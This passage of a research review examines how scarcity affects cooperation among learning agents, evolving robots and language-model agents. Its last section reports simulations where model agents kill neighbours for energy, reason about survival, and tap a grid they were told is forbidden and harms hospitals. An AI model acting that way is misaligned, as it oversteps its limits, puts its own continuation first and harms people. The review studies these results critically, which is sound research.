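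Mori and Johnson used a clustering algorithm, set to find three clusters, to sort 154 agents from different runs into "tribes" by their behavior. The agents didn't form these groups themselves. The three tribes were named Opportunistic, Aggressive and Conservative. Opportunistic agents requested the resource in about 85% of rounds but seldom succeeded, while Conservative agents requested it in only 20%, and their longest stretch without it averaged 73.5 rounds.

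The cluster figures are also hard to reconcile with the overload rates. In the runs with four large models, 19 of the 20 agents were in the Aggressive cluster, whose 42 members contributed to an overload in 21% of rounds on average. But if 72.5% of rounds overload and each overload takes at least three of the four agents, the average agent must contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs.

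Communication between agents may not eliminate congestion. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let language-model agents talk to one another in a simulated town with a bar. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, the 20 agents formed social groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity.

### Shared evidence and identical choices

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) provide the clearest evidence that similar agents can crowd one another, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. They tested five recent models on the two-server example introduced earlier in this section. Nine jobs had one round left before the deadline, with room for six on server A and two on server B. Each agent controlled one job and was told only to complete it. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but the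 official status report, two rounds out of date, still listed it as down. The agents also saw a record showing that a request to A had just succeeded.

If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The nine agents can complete at most eight jobs, which they do when seven are at A and two are at B. If all nine are at A, they complete six. If each agent independently chooses A with probability 0.74, they complete 7.40 on average.

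None of the five models did that well. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to server A and completed about 6 jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs.

Greed can't explain the crowding at A, because an agent that cared only about its own job should have switched to B. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. Haiku chose A every time even when the agents were told that nine of them were still active.

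The agents had all received the same prompt and so tended to give the same answer. To test this explanation, Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, each had a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

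| | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions with shared numbers and 158 of 216 with different numbers, so average demand can't explain the improvement. With different numbers, however, agents in the same group no longer all responded alike.

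These results are much stronger evidence about correlated choices than Mori and Johnson's, but they don't show that more capable models are worse. Sol and Opus had more time to reason than Luna and Haiku, but all four crowded onto A in the same way. Including different numbers in the requests helped Sol and Gemini, while Haiku still chose A unanimously and Luna barely changed. Opus refused many of the requests that contained a number, so its results are hard to compare.

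Haiku did spread its requests when it had an explicit rule for using the numbers. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A. Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. The average was below the maximum of eight because the number of agents assigned to B varied by chance. Guaranteeing eight would require assigning places to the agents as a group.

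Information about past demand can also synchronize agents. In an earlier test, 16 Luna agents shared two servers that were working normally. The larger could handle six jobs per round and the smaller could handle two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 first chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then all switched to the smaller one, and the eight remaining after that all switched back. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts, because most of the rejected agents tried the larger server again.

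Crowding onto one server does harm only when demand exceeds what that server can handle in time. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had one more round, Haiku still sent every job to A but lost nothing. The same behavior can therefore look harmless in one environment and harmful in another, which matters to anyone choosing a training environment's capacity.

### When asking for more always pays

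In the two-server test, an agent could have improved its own chances by going where the others weren't. A different rule for handling overload can make each agent better off by adding to the congestion. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment of this kind, in which five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server. The server supplies 20 teraflops of computing power per round, and each agent requests between 2 and 8. If the total request, X, is above 20, each agent receives only

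its request × (20/X)²

If all five agents request 4, each receives 4. If all five request 8, the total is 40 and each receives 2, so the server delivers 10, half its capacity. It can deliver 20 again in the next round.

The formula gives each agent a reason to ask for as much as it can. These are the teraflops that one agent receives:

| | Other four request 4 each | Other four request 8 each |
|---|---|---|
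| **Agent requests 4** | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| **Agent requests 8** | 5.56 | 2.00 |

Requesting 8 is better in both columns, and the formula gives the same answer for any other requests within the limits. Five agents that each follow this reasoning end up with half of what they could have had. This is a social dilemma with the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the El Farol problem, where the best choice depends on what the others do.

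The researchers ran the game for five rounds under three sets of instructions. One told the agents to put the quality of their own work ahead of avoiding overload, another reversed that order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents received a report on how much computing power they had been allocated and how far the server had cut their requests.

The server lost the most capacity when agents were told to put their own work first. The other two instructions reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Some agents kept their requests high even after the reports showed that the total was too large.

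The instructions clearly influenced the agents, but every version asked for high-quality work, and more computing power always improved the agents' scores. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond when a prompt gives them competing goals, not that they developed a competitive tendency by themselves. The researchers also didn't vary the server's capacity, so the results don't show whether agents would have asked for more or less computing power if it had been scarcer, or by how much.

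## Competition for food among evolving robots and artificial organisms

A food source with room for only a few robots at a time also becomes congested. Researchers who breed robots, instead of training them with rewards, add another kind of competition because they compare the robots' scores to decide which controllers to copy. A behavior spreads if the controllers that produce it are copied more than others. Whether crowding leads these robots to help or hinder one another depends on which robots compete for places in the next generation and on whether the researchers select individuals or whole groups.

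### Who competes with whom

Suppose ten unrelated robots are searching for food, and the one that finds it can switch on a light that guides the others there. If it does, the finder loses 10 points because of the crowding, while each of the other nine gains 5.

A reinforcement learner that receives only its own points would learn to leave the light off. Selecting the best individuals has the same effect, because a robot that never signals still gains from its neighbors' signals. But if the researchers copy every member of the best groups, selection favors signaling. Signaling raises the group's average by (9 × 5 − 10)/10 = 3.5 points, so groups with more signalers tend to be copied.

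Selection can also favor a robot that makes its rivals do worse, but this depends on how the researchers choose which robots to keep. If they keep the best two robots from every group of ten, pushing a groupmate off the food improves a robot's own chances even when it earns no points by doing so. If they keep the best 200 of 1,000 robots from all groups together, the same push barely improves its chances, because each groupmate is only one of 999 competitors.

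### Giving away the location of food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied robots that revealed a food source just by being near it. They simulated 100 groups of 10 robots in a square arena three meters wide. Food and poison were near opposite corners, and both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close to one. A robot gained a point for each time step near the food and lost one for each time step near the poison. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

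After ten trials of 1,200 steps each, the researchers recombined and mutated the genomes of the best 200 of the 1,000 robots and assigned the offspring to new groups at random, so groupmates were unrelated. They repeated this for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

Every robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see. In one version of the experiment, each robot's light came on at random half the time. Even this random light became useful for locating food, because the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, and a cluster of robots gives off more light than a lone one. From about the tenth generation, robots were attracted to blue light.

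To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them from most to least blue. They then recorded how often the food lay in the quarter of each rank, which gives four proportions, p₁ to p₄. The information index is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if the light always predicts its direction.

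In the main version, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get that value if, for example, the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each other quarter 16% of the time. The index then fell steeply until generation 46. From generation 53 on, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

Robots lost nothing by emitting light, so Mitri and colleagues attribute the change to crowding around the food. They didn't test this by making room for all ten robots, but a robot had no other obvious reason to hide the food. A robot's nine groupmates made up less than 1% of its competitors for places in the next generation, so helping them would have done it little harm if they hadn't got in its way.

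### Why the robots never stopped signaling

The information never fell to zero. After generation 36, robots were still slightly attracted to blue light, with an average response of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.2 when the light was random.

Mitri and colleagues argue that selection against lighting up near food weakens as fewer robots do it. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, so a robot that lights up near food attracts competitors. Once most robots stay dark there, following the light is less useful, and robots become less attracted to it. A robot that still lights up then loses little, so selection no longer removes new mutations that switch the light back on. The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but not overwhelming. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to blue, but this relationship was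 statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

The weak selection left a lot of variety. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

The researchers also ran a version with far fewer mutations after generation 250. The robots then lit up near the food about 8% of the time instead of 12%, but their light revealed no less about where the food was. Fewer harmful mutations had made the robots better foragers, so more of them were at the food, and their success at finding it was part of the reason their light revealed its location.

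### Honest and misleading signals

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) used a nearly identical arena but varied relatedness and the level of selection, both of which the 2009 study held fixed. Colonies consisted of either ten unrelated robots or ten clones. The researchers bred from either the best 200 individuals or all the members of the best 20 colonies. For each of the four combinations, they compared 20 populations that could use blue light with 20 that couldn't.

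| | Best individuals selected | Best colonies selected |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated robots** | Misleading signals; colonies did worse than without lights | Useful signals; colonies did better |
| **Clones** | Useful signals; colonies did better | Useful signals; colonies did better |

Eight robots could fit around the food in every case, so crowding alone didn't determine whether signals were honest. Signals became useful if the robots were clones or if selection acted on whole colonies, and either condition was enough by itself.

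When the researchers combined clones with colony selection, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. The other eight lit up mainly near the poison, and nearly all of these evolved to avoid blue. The populations that signaled food scored higher on average, at about 260 compared with 197 for those that signaled poison. But no population switched from one signaling system to the other during the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have disrupted communication.

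Robots signaled poison much more often in populations that had both clones and colony selection than in populations that had only one of the two. Robots that had detected poison signaled 82% of the time with both, 18% with clones and individual selection, and 24% with unrelated robots and colony selection.

Unrelated robots under individual selection lit up away from the food, yet in 17 of 20 populations the others still tended to approach the light. Floreano and colleagues think this attraction is left over from the early generations, when robots lit up at random and the light was brightest near the food, so following it made sense. Robots could then draw competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere.

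They call this strategy deceptive. Later measurements suggest that word is slightly too strong, since the light still carried a little information about the food under the same kind of selection. Robots may have done better by following the light than by ignoring it, even though they had evolved to reveal less.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, compared five levels of relatedness in groups of eight robots, with room for only six at the food. As relatedness increased, the robots' blue light signals became a more reliable guide to the food and the robots foraged better. When robots in a control experiment couldn't see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to their foraging. This is good evidence that the more closely related robots did better because of their signals, though the total amount of signaling wasn't correlated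 with relatedness.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a condition for when a gene that makes its carrier help others should spread:

r b > c

Here c is the fitness the helper gives up, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Suppose c = 1 and b = 3. At r = 0.25, the gene for helping gains 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 through the recipient and loses 1 through the helper, so helping declines. At r = 0.5, the gene gains 1.5 and still loses 1, so helping spreads. With these values, helping spreads when r is above 1/3.

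In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and adds 3 to the other agent's score, whatever the other agent does.

In groups that contain clones, relatedness is easy to calculate. If G is the chance that a robot's groupmate is its clone and P is the chance that a random member of the population is, then

r = (G − P) / (1 − P)

For example, a group of eight might contain three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. The chance that two randomly chosen groupmates are clones is 1/4. In a large population P is close to zero, so r is about 0.25. If every robot in the population had the same genome, groupmates would be no more alike than any other two robots, and there would be no genetic variation for selection to act on.

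### Testing the rule with 500 populations

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, built a simulation in which they could set all three quantities in the rule. Eight small robots shared an arena with eight food items, which they had to find and push to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. Keeping the reward earned the robot c, while sharing it earned the robot nothing and split b equally among the other seven.

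The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they ran 20 populations of 200 groups each for 500 generations. The robots started with random genomes and shared about half of their items.

In every case, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. When r equaled c/b, the average level of sharing stayed near half, but individual populations drifted in different directions, as expected if neither behavior has an advantage. Unrelated robots kept nearly everything even when sharing benefited the group 100 times as much as keeping benefited the robot.

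The close fit comes partly from the design, because the experimenters set the costs and benefits in advance and calculated fitness from them. But the design didn't guarantee success. The rule predicted the outcome even though many derivations of it assume that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently, and neither was true of these robots. In one of the conditions the researchers examined, about 40% of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of a mutation often depended on other genes.

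Waibel and colleagues didn't vary the food supply. In their experiment, a shortage would affect sharing only if it changed the robots' genetic relatedness (r) or the ratio of the sharer's fitness loss (c) to the recipients' fitness gain (b).

### When relatedness isn't enough

The kind of food available can also determine whether robots work alone or together. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which a single robot could push small tokens, but large ones needed at least two robots. Delivering a large token earned 1 point for each of the ten robots in a group, while delivering a small one earned 1 point only for the robot that pushed it. When the arena held only large tokens, robots in all 20 populations evolved to cooperate in pushing them.

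When small tokens were also available, unrelated robots specialized in those, although a large token was worth ten times as much to the group. Related robots cooperated on the large tokens even though this left them somewhat worse off individually, according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. Removing the small tokens therefore had much the same effect as making the robots related.

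Relatedness also had a clear effect in pairs. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones evolved to help often, while those paired with unrelated robots evolved to avoid helping and helped less than they would have by chance.

But related robots don't always evolve the skills they need to cooperate. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* paired each robot with its own clone in a hunting game where one robot could catch a hare but catching a stag took two. Only four of the 30 runs that started with hare-hunting populations evolved cooperative hunting. Like the clones that blocked their charging station, these robots had no conflict of interest but still had to evolve a way to coordinate.

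### When relatives compete with each other

Hamilton's rule includes the benefit that help brings to relatives. In a full environment, though, an extra survivor displaces another individual, and if that individual is also a relative, part of the benefit is lost. Platt and Bever, in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation*, recount Hamilton's example of siblings in the same womb. The siblings are closely related, but their mother has limited resources, so whatever one sibling gives up merely goes to another.

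They also explain a model by Taylor (1992) in which the two effects cancel exactly. The population lives in patches with F breeding sites each, and every site is full. A helper has c fewer offspring, and its help adds b offspring to the patch as a whole, some of them its own. Each young animal stays in its patch with probability s. The average relatedness within a patch is

R = 1 / [F − (F − 1)s²]

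so it is higher when more of the young stay home. The net effect on the helper's genes is

R b − c − s²R (b − c)

The last term is the cost of crowding. Help produces b − c extra young, a fraction s of them stay, and each one that stays displaces an animal whose relatedness to the helper is sR. With four sites per patch, c = 1 and b = 3, the numbers are:

| | All young leave (s = 0) | Most young stay (s = 0.9) |
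|---|---|---|
| **Average relatedness in the patch** | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| **Benefit through relatives** | 0.75 | 1.91 |
| **Cost to the helper** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Loss from displaced relatives** | 0 | 1.03 |
| **Net effect** | −0.25 | −0.12 |

Help does not spread in either column when the crowding term is included, although it would easily spread in the right-hand column without that term. As long as some young leave, help spreads only if b/F, the helper's own share of the benefit, is greater than c, whatever the value of s. Here, that means b must be above 4. The same condition would apply if the helper's neighbors were unrelated to it.

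Male fig wasps come close to this in nature. In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin describe the wasps' fights over mates as an extreme case, where competition between relatives is severe enough to cancel the advantage of altruism.

Taylor's result depends on every site being full and on animals competing in the same area where they help each other. Platt and Bever argue that many populations don't meet these conditions. Help can spread if there are empty sites for the extra offspring, if the young disperse after helping each other, or if the help raises the local carrying capacity. It can also spread if animals help their neighbors but compete across a wider area.

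Platt and Bever cite an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that supports the last of these conditions. Some strains release molecules that collect scarce iron, which neighboring cells can also use. These strains spread when competition was global but not when it was local. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists another way to reduce local competition, in which relatives move together in groups and so still live among kin.

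In *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013) question whether competition is mainly an obstacle to altruism. They point out that selfish individuals also have to compete, often with each other. In their models, this can give altruists a relative advantage even when the population has almost no kin structure.

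Competition between relatives also explains why the selection procedure matters so much in the robot experiments. Clones had to share a crowded food source, but Floreano and colleagues selected from the whole population, so a colony that fed well could supply more of the next generation. Waibel and colleagues did the same. If either team had instead taken an equal number of genomes from every group, a group would have gained nothing by foraging better, even if its members were still clones and the food, arena and number of robots were unchanged.

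### When shortage favors restraint

Scarcity can also favor altruism when a population would otherwise die out. In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, Montanier and Bredeche simulated a fixed number of robots in a world where the population could survive only if some individuals sacrificed their own interests. The robots evolved to leave energy for others.

The robots reproduced by embodied evolution, without an experimenter choosing which genomes survived. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) describe this method in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*. Each robot sends its genome to others within range and stores the genomes it receives. It later replaces its own controller with a modified version of one of these. Genomes compete even without a set objective, because those that reach more robots leave more copies.

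A greedy robot might stay active longer and meet more robots, but a genome that makes robots exhaust the energy supply eventually has no working robots left to carry it. Robots also exchange genomes locally, so the energy one leaves behind may go to another carrier of its own genome. *Evolution of altruism and spatial dispersion* reports that altruism was strongly correlated with how widely agents spread out, as biological theory predicts, though other interactions in the simulated world could hide the relationship.

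The threat of extinction doesn't guarantee that restraint will evolve in time. Populations in the commons worlds of Hamon and colleagues faced the same kind of threat, and most collapsed.

### Feeding offspring without a fitness function

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues adapted that approach to ask whether parents would evolve to feed their young. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where plants grew at random. Eating a plant gave an adult 20 units of energy. An agent used 0.1 units per step, plus 1 for any action other than standing still, and died when it ran out of energy. With at least 85 units, it could use 30 to produce an offspring, which inherited a slightly mutated copy of its neural network.

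Newborns started with 65 units of energy and couldn't reproduce until they were 100 steps old. A newborn that was active on every step and found no food would die after about 60 steps. An adjacent agent could keep it alive by giving it a plant's worth of energy, but lost the same amount. Agents could see which others were infants and which were their own offspring. The simulation didn't score agents for feeding others.

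The researchers made survival harder for infants in three ways, one at a time. Infants got less energy from plants, or often failed when they tried to eat or to move. Being fed extended infants' lives more as survival got harder. In simulations where this benefit was larger, agents fed each other more and gave more of the food to their own offspring.

Parents might feed their own young more simply because infants that can barely move stay close by. To correct for this, the researchers took the share of feedings that went to an agent's own offspring and subtracted the share of agents it faced that were its offspring. If those shares were 60% and 40%, for instance, the selectivity score was 0.2.

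The estimated benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale, and about 12% of the variation in selectivity. The estimate is imperfect because it compares fed infants with unfed ones, and the fed infants may have lived longer partly because they were born where there was more food.

Two further tests showed that the behavior depended more on living close to kin than on recognizing them. The link between benefit and feeding weakened when agents could no longer recognize their offspring, but it weakened considerably more when offspring appeared at random places instead of next to their parents.

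These results don't mean that scarcer food makes agents more generous, because Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder only for infants. That raised the benefit b but left the cost c to the parent about the same. A general shortage would raise both, since a hungry parent also needs the food more. Competition between relatives was probably limited. Nobody could reproduce when the population reached 2,500, so a surviving infant competed for places with the whole population, not just its family, though it ate from the same plants as its neighbors.

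### Copies of a trained policy

Agents trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connection strengths in small steps to improve a score, often face copies of themselves. They resemble the clones in the robot experiments, but being copies doesn't by itself make them cooperate.

The same Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose two agents use one policy that cooperates with probability p. An agent earns 3p on average if it cooperates and 3p + 1 if it defects. Standard methods credit each agent's action with that agent's own reward and treat the other's behavior as fixed. Defecting earns 1 more on average whatever p is, so training lowers p.

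Now suppose an evolutionary method changes p in both copies at once and scores the pair. Their average payoff is 1 + 2p, so selection raises p. The agents are identical in both cases, but the evolutionary method counts how a policy change affects both copies, while the standard gradient method counts only how an action affects the agent that takes it.

If each agent instead receives its own reward plus a fraction w of its partner's, the advantage of cooperating becomes 3w − 1, which is positive when w is greater than 1/3. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold for relatedness, r. Reward sharing can therefore favor cooperation among trained agents, as relatedness does among evolving ones.

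Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, explain that using a swarm of clones turns a collective decision problem into the simpler problem of optimizing a single controller. This requires a central process that scores the whole swarm. Robots that learn separately have to judge their own contributions, and even a small mismatch between individual and group interests can make the group perform worse. Communication can also suffer, which fits what happened among the unrelated robots with blue lights.

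Agents trained on their own rewards should also learn to hide the location of food if other agents at the food reduce their harvest. They wouldn't need to be genetically unrelated. Random exploration could act as mutation did in the robots, making agents occasionally reveal the location even after hiding it has become the better choice. The robot experiments don't test this, because no robot's controller changed during its lifetime.

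The cancellation that Taylor described doesn't occur in ordinary gradient training, because an agent that helps a copy of itself doesn't push another copy out of the next generation. It could occur if developers trained many versions of a policy and kept only the best. A version that helped its rivals could then lose its place, and that risk would depend partly on whether the developers compared versions within each shared world or across all of them.

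Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined learning and evolution in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents within their lifetimes and natural selection to shape the internal motivations the agents learned from. They built the agents from separate modules so that selection could act at more than one level, and the agents evolved a bias toward cooperation in social dilemmas.

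## Language-model agents in simulated shortage

The gatherers and robots in earlier experiments developed their behavior in the worlds where they trained or evolved. A language model has finished its training, mostly on human writing, before researchers describe a simulated world to it, so a shortage in that world can trigger only reactions that were formed earlier.

That earlier training, which Q-learning agents don't have, makes it harder to tell why a model attacks. It included many stories of famines, sieges and shipwrecks in which desperate characters often steal or kill. A model told that its energy is almost gone may attack because attacking pays, or because such stories usually continue that way.

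*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* also traces the models' survival-minded reasoning to human-written training text. In another simulation study, *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) compares that text to "genetic memory". The comparison is loose, because selection removes genes for unsuccessful behavior, while training text can include a behavior, such as murder in a novel, whether or not it would help an agent in the simulation.

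### Two agents and no food

The survival-instinct study, from August 2025, put eight language models in a version of Sugarscape. Agents spent 1 unit of energy per step to stand still and 2 to move, and they died when they ran out. They could share energy with a neighbor, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent could last about 20 steps by standing still, or about 40 if it killed its neighbor at once.

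GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials and that 83.3% means five of the six.

The researchers didn't run a matching test in which the same two agents had plenty of energy. In a larger simulation with energy sources and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. This is some evidence that shortage made it more aggressive, but the two settings differed in many other ways.

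The researchers also added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The energy, rules and possible actions were the same, so an agent that considered only its payoffs would have had no reason to change its behavior. With six trials per condition, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

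The study interprets the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, which the model sets aside when it is only playing. Imitation of stories in the training data would explain the drop equally well, because the word "game" is associated with different stories. The prompt also asked agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before acting, which encourages a model to write as a fictional character would.

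Another test counts against a general survival instinct. The researchers told an agent to fetch a treasure, and in one version they put a poison zone in the way and warned that it was deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbor in half of the earlier trials, walked into the poison every time, while GPT-4o did so in a third of trials. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strong drive to stay alive, that drive should have shown up in both tests.

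### Power from a hospital grid

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied the power supply. Four copies of the same model try to keep running for 13 turns, which takes 12.5 units of power each. They can draw on a shared battery or transfer power to one another. They can also take 10 units at a time from a city grid, although they are told in the prompt that this is forbidden and directly harms people in hospitals and homes.

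In the scarce condition, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws exactly 2.5. Each agent and the battery start with 15 units in the moderate condition and 30 in the abundant condition. In both, an agent can finish without drawing anything. Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models, with ten runs per condition. The table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents together tapped the grid, for seven of the models and for all eleven combined.

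| | Abundant | Moderate | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| **o4-mini** | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B** | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B** | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Average of all eleven** | 11.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 |

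The four models at the top tapped the grid more in shortage than in abundance. Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that for many models, scarcity systematically leads to more unethical behavior. But in all four, most of the increase came between abundance and the moderate condition, where no agent needed extra power. These agents seem to have reacted more to a smaller number in the prompt than to a real threat. On turn 5 of 13, one Gemini agent called its 16 units "dangerously low", although they would have lasted to the end with several left over.

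Agents almost never transferred power at any supply level, so shortage can't be the reason. The prompt probably contributed. It made survival the agents' primary goal and included a warning that every turn spent talking used up precious power. Transferring power required both agents to be at a discussion table, and moving there took a whole turn.

The models that did not use the grid often failed to survive the shortage. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, only 45% of agents lasted to the end. Together the agents acquired about as much power as the battery held, so the problem must have been how they divided it. An agent could draw up to 5 units in a turn, and two agents that each took that much would leave nothing for the other two. Nearly all the harm fell on other agents and came from taking too much of a permitted resource, so a count of forbidden acts would not include it.

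Mohammadi and Yavari then changed the prompt for two of the models that tapped the grid most. They told the agents that tapping it would make them feel guilty, and that giving or receiving power would make them feel satisfied and connected. In the scarce condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average fell from 36.0 taps to 8.5, and Qwen 2.5 72B's fell from 31.3 to 20.8. Some agents anticipated the guilt and tapped anyway, intending to make amends later. Qwen's average fell further, to 6.9, when agents received the message only after they had tapped the grid.

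### Fewer jobs and cheaper thinking

In the next simulation, agents use up energy by producing text. Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, had five small language models earn energy by answering exam questions. Each call to a model costs

0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model produces and S is its size, between 4 and 9. A model of size 9 that produces 10,000 tokens therefore pays 450 units, while one of size 4 pays 300. Easy, medium and hard questions pay 200, 500 and 800 units, and agents that solve the same question split the payment. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

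The researchers ran every version of the simulation with two goals, telling each agent to maximize its own energy in some runs and the group's total energy in others. They created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round.

With the selfish goal, the three smallest models still ran for all 30 rounds. One of the two larger models lasted 9.2 rounds on average instead of 14.0, but the other lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2. Two of the small models became more efficient with the group goal, perhaps because a shorter list of jobs required less reasoning.

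A simpler reason halving the jobs did so little is that there were still enough for every agent. Each of the five agents can attempt one job per round, and six jobs remained. Well-paid jobs became harder to get, though, with two hard questions per round instead of four. Agents chose the same job as one another more often, 17.2 times per run compared with 12.8 under the selfish goal.

Changing the goal affected donations much more clearly than halving the number of jobs. With 12 jobs and the selfish goal, no agent donated energy. With the group goal, donations made up 29% of one model's actions. It donated mostly to restart the larger models, and sometimes shut down as a result. Halving the jobs changed each model's share of donations by no more than 6 percentage points.

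In another version of the experiment, in effect a stronger test of supply, Hansen and colleagues removed the size penalty. This cut the energy used per token by half for the smallest models and by two-thirds for the largest. No agent ran out of energy, and donations fell to zero even with the group goal. So agents gave only when they had a reason to care about the group and a member was in need. Shortage made these agents more generous, much as harder conditions for infants led the evolving agents in Taylor-Davies and colleagues' study to feed infants more.

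The researchers also let agents give up 10 units and their turn to spoil a job for everyone. Only one model did so, four times, always with the selfish goal. But they offered this option with the full 12 jobs, so it isn't known whether agents would have used it more in a shortage.

### Trade and attacks as food costs rise

Pasichnyk's simulation, the Survival Arena, varies the amount of food an agent has to eat each turn. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, share a grid of 81 squares with eight food sources. Each source grows 3 units per turn, so the grid produces 24 units per turn. Agents can gather, move, trade, rest, train or attack, and they die if their food runs out.

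The idea comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that people and animals perform best under moderate stress. Pasichnyk reports that cooperation follows the same pattern, with trades peaking at a moderate food cost. The table adds two rates and an estimate of how many agents the food could sustain (24 divided by the food cost per agent, rounded down).

| Food eaten per agent per turn | 2 | 2 (repeat) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
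|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents the food could sustain** | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Length of game in turns** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 20 |
| **Trades** | 11 | 12 | 12 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| **Trades per 10 turns** | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| **Attacks** | 76 | 85 | 63 | 61 | 39 | 19 |
| **Attacks per 10 turns** | 12.7 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

The peak of 29 trades comes from a single game. Without it, the counts range from 8 to 16 and show no clear curve. The fall to 8 trades at the highest cost has little to do with willingness to trade, because that game lasted only 20 turns. Its agents traded about twice as often per turn as agents with the lowest cost.

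The number of attacks also fell mostly because agents died sooner, from 76 in one of the least demanding games to 19 in the most demanding. Attacks made up around 12% of all actions in the least demanding games and 9.5% in the most demanding. This is a slight decline at most, and it doesn't suggest that hunger made the agents more violent.

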